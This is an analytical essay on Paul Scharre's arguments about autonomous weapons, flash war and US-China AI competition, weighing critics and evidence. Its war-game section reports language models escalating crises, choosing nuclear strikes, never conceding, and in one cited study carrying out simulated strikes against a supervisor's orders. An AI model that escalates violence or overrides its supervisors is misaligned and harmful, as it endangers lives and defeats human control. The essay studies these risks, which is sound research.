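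Later events support parts of each side's case. Governments now mass-produce small lethal drones, though to attack soldiers and vehicles rather than whole cities. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two law professors, says that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Choussat (2026) argues that most of the technology for a real slaughterbot is already at the front, including fist-sized aircraft and software that tracks people, but treats the finished weapon as still to come. Troops in Ukraine protect roads and vehicles with nets, so Scharre was right about physical barriers, but many drones get through.

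No terrorist group is known to have carried out anything like the attacks in the film. This supports Scharre's forecast so far, but it can't settle the argument yet, because the finished weapon hasn't spread. He also underestimated how much of the change would come from national armies. In 2020 he told the Future of Life Institute that any arms race in autonomous weapons would be "a very strange one because no one is building the weapons", which no longer describes the situation well.

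### The limits he supports

Scharre's attack on the film didn't mean he opposed every ban. In the same interview he called one argument for a total ban "pretty reasonable and defensible", though he was describing it rather than adopting it. The laws of war allowed armies to use land mines if they marked and recorded the minefields, but many armies scattered mines from the air, so campaigners concluded that governments could not be trusted with them. The argument was that armies might also use autonomous weapons carelessly, even if lawful uses were possible.

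His own proposals are narrower. *Army of None* already considered a ban on weapons that target people and a general principle of human judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022), he and Megan Lamberth studied which past agreements had worked. They found that complete bans usually work better than rules on when armies may use a weapon. Bans on poison gas and blinding lasers have largely held, while rules limiting which targets submarines and bombers could attack collapsed in wartime. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference; countries kept to it mostly because they feared retaliation in kind.

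Limits on AI are also hard to verify, because inspectors can't see a weapon's software from outside and a government could change it after they leave. One solution in the report is to ban all small armed drones, however simple their software, because inspectors can see the drones themselves. As an example, the report cites a proposal that Scharre wrote with Russell and five other researchers. Another option is to regulate visible behaviour, such as how close an autonomous warship may come to another ship.

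A ban on all armed small drones would go further than many of Scharre's critics might expect of him, but it is much less plausible now than it was in 2022. He and Lamberth warned that restraint becomes harder once armies depend on a weapon, and small drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance with the ban on targeting people, because a drone that attacks tanks may need only new software to attack their crews.

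Scharre sounded more worried in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, published in Foreign Affairs in February 2024. A drone made by the Ukrainian company Saker could reportedly attack without human oversight, and he took this as a sign that the chance to regulate such weapons was "closing fast". He urged governments to agree on practical rules. This answers the claim that he is indifferent to the danger, but it won't satisfy people who object to the weapons themselves, because his rules would leave most of these weapons legal.

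### *Four Battlegrounds* and the race with China

Divya Siddarth (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, noted that Scharre "carefully sidesteps" the term "arms race" while arguing that the United States must win one. Scharre's book describes a race "to lead in AI and write the rules of the next century". Siddarth, who directs the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, agreed with much of his programme, including easier immigration for scientists and closer links between the military and start-ups. But she objected that races tend to crowd out good governance, whatever people call them.

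Siddarth also wrote that the book doesn't develop the "positive agenda for AI governance" that Scharre himself says democracies must offer. She found little in it about the few companies that control the leading models, workers who lose their jobs, or how citizens could influence decisions about AI. The omission matters because Scharre's case for American leadership rests on protecting democracy. Siddarth suggested an international body to monitor AI's effects, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

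Peter McCluskey made a harsher charge in his *Book review* on the web forum LessWrong. He estimated that about a quarter of the book describes how China oppresses its people, couldn't see what this had to do with the future of war, and concluded that Scharre was "mostly focused on convincing the US to go to war with China". McCluskey was guessing at Scharre's motive, and Siddarth's review suggests a better explanation, which is that Scharre covers Chinese surveillance because he thinks the country that leads in AI will shape how others use it. McCluskey also acknowledged that Scharre denies there is an arms race. Still, so much material about Chinese abuses may make readers less willing to accept the agreements with Beijing that Scharre wants.

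Scharre published his case against the term "arms race" two years before the book, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's threshold for abnormal spending, which is growth of more than 10 percent a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5 percent. He also cited a Bloomberg estimate that put AI research and development at $5 billion, or about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's 2020 budget. That is too little to drive an arms race in total spending, but the estimate doesn't show how fast AI spending was growing, and it is now six years old.

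The definition doesn't address Siddarth's point that the label makes little difference. A later part of the article comes closer, where Scharre argues that the United States and China face a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Germany, for example, developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French research into poison gas, which led to more suffering on both sides for little military gain. He thinks AI could lead to a similar contest in speed, which he admits would be an arms race in the biological sense, like a predator and its prey each evolving to outrun the other. He therefore urged governments not to make claims about an "AI arms race", because these might encourage rivals to take shortcuts, but his book's talk of a race to control the future is hard to reconcile with that advice.

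Arbel and Tokson make a broader case against describing AI competition with China as a race, though they criticise the Trump administration, members of Congress and industry lobbyists rather than Scharre. They argue that AI development, unlike a race, has no finish line. They also think that people who call it a race misjudge how China catches up, because American advances help Chinese companies. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Treating AI as a race may also create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a sign of aggression.

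Much of this is compatible with Scharre's own views, since he too thinks that algorithms spread quickly. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, and one of their examples is the machinery for making advanced chips, which is central to his case for export controls. Their account of how rivals provoke each other is close to the one he gave in 2021. They differ from him mainly on policy, because they want Washington to drop the idea of a race, while Scharre wrote that it should not "refrain from AI competition" but try to make the competition safer.

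### Whether a lead and restraint are compatible

Scharre thinks a country can pursue both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated arms treaties during the Cold War. A military would give up little by making the nuclear promise he wants, and careful testing can be an advantage because a weapon that fails is useless. He and Lamberth argued in the CNAS report that export controls might also help arms control later by keeping chip production among a few producers. They added that the controls could have the opposite effect if they pushed China to build its own chip industry faster.

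The two goals conflict when a limit would take away an advantage that one side thinks it has, or when neither side trusts the other's motives. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) reported conversations with retired Chinese military leaders, who regarded the Pentagon's "responsible AI" principles as a bad-faith attempt to avoid treaty talks. American observers were just as suspicious of China, which had proposed banning only autonomous weapons that nobody can recall and that kill indiscriminately. In 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the United States, China, Russia and Israel all refused to sign even a voluntary joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain.

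Scharre's recent advice leans towards speed. In March 2026 he wrote that the Pentagon's new AI strategy "rightly focuses on speed" and that the processes for checking whether AI is reliable "will need to catch up" (Scharre, 2026). He also wrote that troops deserve AI they can trust. But in 2021 he had used the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, to explain what can happen when checking falls behind. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000.

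## Critics who say he overstates the dangers or the human role, and what tests show

Other critics think Scharre is too cautious. They argue that an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't, and that people make these decisions less well than he assumes. They usually object to a position he shares with many others, and their published arguments rarely depend on anything he wrote.

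### The case for faster weapons

T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, made the moral argument for autonomous weapons in *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, published by the Atlantic Council in 2023. He doesn't mention Scharre. Ukraine had ordered 200,000 drones for delivery that year, and both armies were jamming the radio links that pilots use to steer them. Autonomous drones don't need those links, and Hammes sees no other practical way to use thousands of drones at once. He concludes that it is unethical for a government to send its citizens to war without such weapons. He also doubts that human control protects anyone's dignity, since people often kill out of fatigue, anger or prejudice.

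An incident in July 1988 gives his argument some support. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

Hammes also argues that autonomous weapons have existed for decades. In 1979 the United States fielded the Captor, a sea mine that released a torpedo when its sensors confirmed a target in range. More than ten countries operate the Harpy, a loitering drone, and he thinks many newer loitering drones would need only a software upgrade to become autonomous.

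The Captor is a weak precedent for a drone over a city, because it targeted submarines, almost none of which are civilian. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that the new software is "trained, not programmed". Nobody can reliably predict what it will do in conditions unlike its training, and developers want to use it in towns and ground combat as well as in air defence.

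Hammes's complaint about Directive 3000.09 is less convincing. He calls its approval process "inherently slow", but as of 2019 no weapon had needed to go through it, so until then it could have delayed weapons only by discouraging people from proposing them. Brecher, Niemi and Hill similarly blamed "self-imposed and self-important legal and ethical constraints" for putting American forces at risk. A rebuttal on War on the Rocks pointed out that American policy doesn't prohibit developing lethal autonomous weapons.

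Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect militaries to give AI more and more authority. They call the "indispensable superiority of human intuition" a dangerous assumption that is "unjustified by the facts". In *Beyond Intuition*, a podcast from the college's War Room, they discuss how human intervention can become a bottleneck. But they also want robust arms control, which puts them closer to Scharre than to Deptula, a retired Air Force general. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula argues that autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical and that attempts to ban them are counterproductive.

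Scharre accepts that faster machines can give one side an advantage, but he told 80,000 Hours that humans might struggle to control the escalation once both sides have them. Hammes doesn't discuss escalation. Both men could be right, because Hammes is writing about how to win a war that has already started, while flash war is mainly a danger in the crisis before a war.

### War games and simulated crises

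Researchers can't stage a flash war, so they have used war games instead. The closest test of Scharre's idea is a game that RAND, an American research institute, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players managed a conventional conflict with forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and adjusted their machines' autonomy to signal resolve. The machines' speed led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

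This was one exploratory game about machines that mostly didn't exist yet. The designers and referees of such games have to assume how the machines would react, so the result makes Scharre's mechanism more plausible but doesn't show how likely it is.

More recent studies let language models make the decisions. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at some point, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, in which simulated nuclear strikes went ahead against a supervisor's orders.

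Instructions greatly affect how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model that had little safety training, running it ten times at each setting. When they told the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 percent. However, they didn't measure whether the countries still achieved their aims when they escalated less, which Hammes would want to know.

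Payne (2026) reported the most alarming results in *AI Arms and Influence*. Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then acted simultaneously. Their actions could differ from their announcements. They had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

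In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for nuclear threats, but Payne found threats or other nuclear signals in every game. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

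GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This fits Scharre's worry about time pressure, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

The rules also encouraged escalation, because whichever side chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspected in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that game design might explain a good deal of the escalation. They let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of picking them from a menu. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told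 that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers, and in each they had to choose one of a few listed actions to recommend to a country. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

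These figures differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both players made a choice each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's rules, having an opponent who fights back, or differences between the models.

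The benchmark also showed that the models often gave inconsistent advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10 percent when advising the United States. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would be more consistent.

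Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating games between models as evidence of how human leaders would behave. They suspect that models escalate because the published literature they learned from contains much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a more realistic game, in which human players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI. The AI kept up enough pressure to affect the course of the crisis, but as in the games between models, it was playing a government rather than controlling weapons.

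None of the language-model studies tests flash war directly. The models either answer single questions or choose their moves in rounds, so reaction speed doesn't affect the outcome. They also deliberate about war, which the software on a drone or missile battery does not do. A flash war as Scharre describes it needs only two fast systems that respond to each other, and neither has to favour escalation. A better test would connect realistic weapons software from two sides that hadn't seen each other's code, and measure how often human supervisors intervened in time.

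### What has happened in combat

The best-documented failures of fast automated weapons happened in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 23 March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile, and the crew fired. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

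On 2 April another battery's computer showed an incoming missile that didn't exist. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired without a further order. The battery hit a US Navy F/A-18.

In the first case, a person in the loop approved the mistake, and in the second, people misunderstood what the machine would do next. The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and recommended more operator involvement and control. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. This supports Scharre's case for checking each shot, at least when there is time, but it isn't evidence of flash war, because no enemy machine was responding and the shooting didn't spread.

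Autonomy has spread in Ukraine mostly for the reason Hammes gives. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that the Ukrainian army uses loitering drones that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight, when jamming is most likely to cut the link. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, though, so the absence of a flash war there is weak evidence about whether similar weapons could start one elsewhere.

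The American war with Iran in 2026 is a better test of whether people can keep up. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, which cites US Central Command, American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 by 9 April. They used an AI-assisted system meant to reduce targeting decisions from days to seconds. The average doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking a particular strike, since many people share the work and planners can prepare targets in advance. Still, at this pace, a rule that a human must approve each target might mean very little in practice.

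No publicly documented clash fits the definition of a flash war. In Iran, AI helped one side carry out a war that its government had chosen to fight. Scharre expects machines on physical battlefields to become too fast for humans to control only over several decades, so the lack of a case doesn't refute him yet. But there is still much less evidence for flash wars, his best-known warning, than for his more modest claim that automated weapons can fail faster than their crews can correct them.

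### Centaurs or minotaurs

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) accept that people and machines will fight together but doubt that the people will be in charge. They use "minotaur", the Greek monster with a bull's head on a man's body, as a name for teams in which a machine directs the humans.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that AI has improved faster at analysis and planning than robots have at moving through mud or handling unfamiliar objects, so it is easier to replace a commander who allocates targets than a soldier who loads a gun or clears a building. They expect artillery units to work much like Amazon's warehouses, where software decides where to store products and which ones to ship, and workers couldn't find them without its directions. People would haul and load the weapons while a computer chose the targets.

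Sparrow and Henschke think automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong, can also turn a team into a minotaur without anyone deciding that it should. If soldiers wear headsets that identify threats, and the software is usually right and sees more than they do, ignoring it may endanger their comrades. Soldiers would gradually come to treat its advice as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect this has already happened with the C-RAM, Scharre's example of a centaur, because an operator who almost never disagrees with the machine isn't really in charge of it.

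The argument is strongest for land warfare. Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that drones avoid most of the problems with mud and doors, so in the air machines may take over the physical work as well as command. They also admit that whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on which people you count. A squad that takes orders from an AI is a minotaur, but if a human officer commands the AI, the larger unit may still be a centaur.

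In a 2023 debate with Sparrow on an Army War College podcast, Scharre conceded that humans no longer add value in chess, the game that gave him the model for the centaur. He therefore can't rely on the chess comparison to show that human judgment will keep improving the result. The concession doesn't settle the question for war, because chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board.

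### Whether people improve the machine's decisions

Outside chess, the evidence is mixed. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding the AI usually helped when people were better than it, but adding a person usually made results worse when the AI was better.

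Two of the experiments illustrate this. In one, people correctly identified birds in photographs 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. In the other, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73 percent of the time and people 55 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. The losses came mostly in tasks where someone had to make a decision, the kind Scharre cares about.

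The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, so they tested older AI, and few resembled combat. If the pattern holds as AI improves, a human partner would lower the average score on more tasks. However, a weapon operator's value may lie in rare cases, such as Petrov's false alarm, and an average over ordinary cases could easily miss the value of someone who prevents one catastrophe.

A person supervising an AI system has to notice its mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in an experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants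 were members of the public, not trained operators, but the result suggests that a short course on AI could make a crew more trusting without making it more careful.

A newer medical trial is less encouraging about training. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose a set of cases with help from a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for those whose advice contained no planted errors. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient differs from deciding whether to fire, but the doctors had expertise and time that a Patriot crew often lacks.

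### Whether people should decide anyway

Scharre makes two claims in favor of the centaur, a team of human and machine. The first is that people improve the team's performance. Experiments can test this claim, and it is becoming harder to defend for routine, high-speed tasks. The second is that people should make some decisions even if a machine would make them more accurately. Tests can't disprove this, but they can show how much accuracy is lost by leaving those decisions to people.

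Sparrow and Henschke examine several reasons for the second claim. One is Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as tools, since it is hard to see how a machine that sends soldiers to their deaths could respect them as he required. Another is that a free citizen shouldn't be subject to arbitrary power, and a machine can't take part in the exchange of reasons that would justify its orders. But human officers also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, often without explaining why, so Sparrow and Henschke find it difficult to state either objection in a way that condemns only machines. They still feel that something would be wrong with machines giving such orders. They expect the law to settle who is to blame by holding a human further up the chain of command responsible.

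They also point out that if it is wrong for a machine to order a soldier into danger, it is hard to explain why a machine may kill an enemy. Scharre accepts some autonomous weapons, so he can't easily adopt that principle without explaining why it doesn't rule out those weapons.

The risk of requiring a human decision depends on the task. In missile defence, a few seconds' delay could kill the people the system protects, and Scharre accepts human supervision there instead. For nuclear weapons, even a conservative advocate of military AI accepts most of his position. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. The hard cases fall between these two,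 such as when a drone has lost its communications link and found what may be a tank. A human veto could then save a family in a farm vehicle, or it could let a real tank reach the soldiers it is about to attack.
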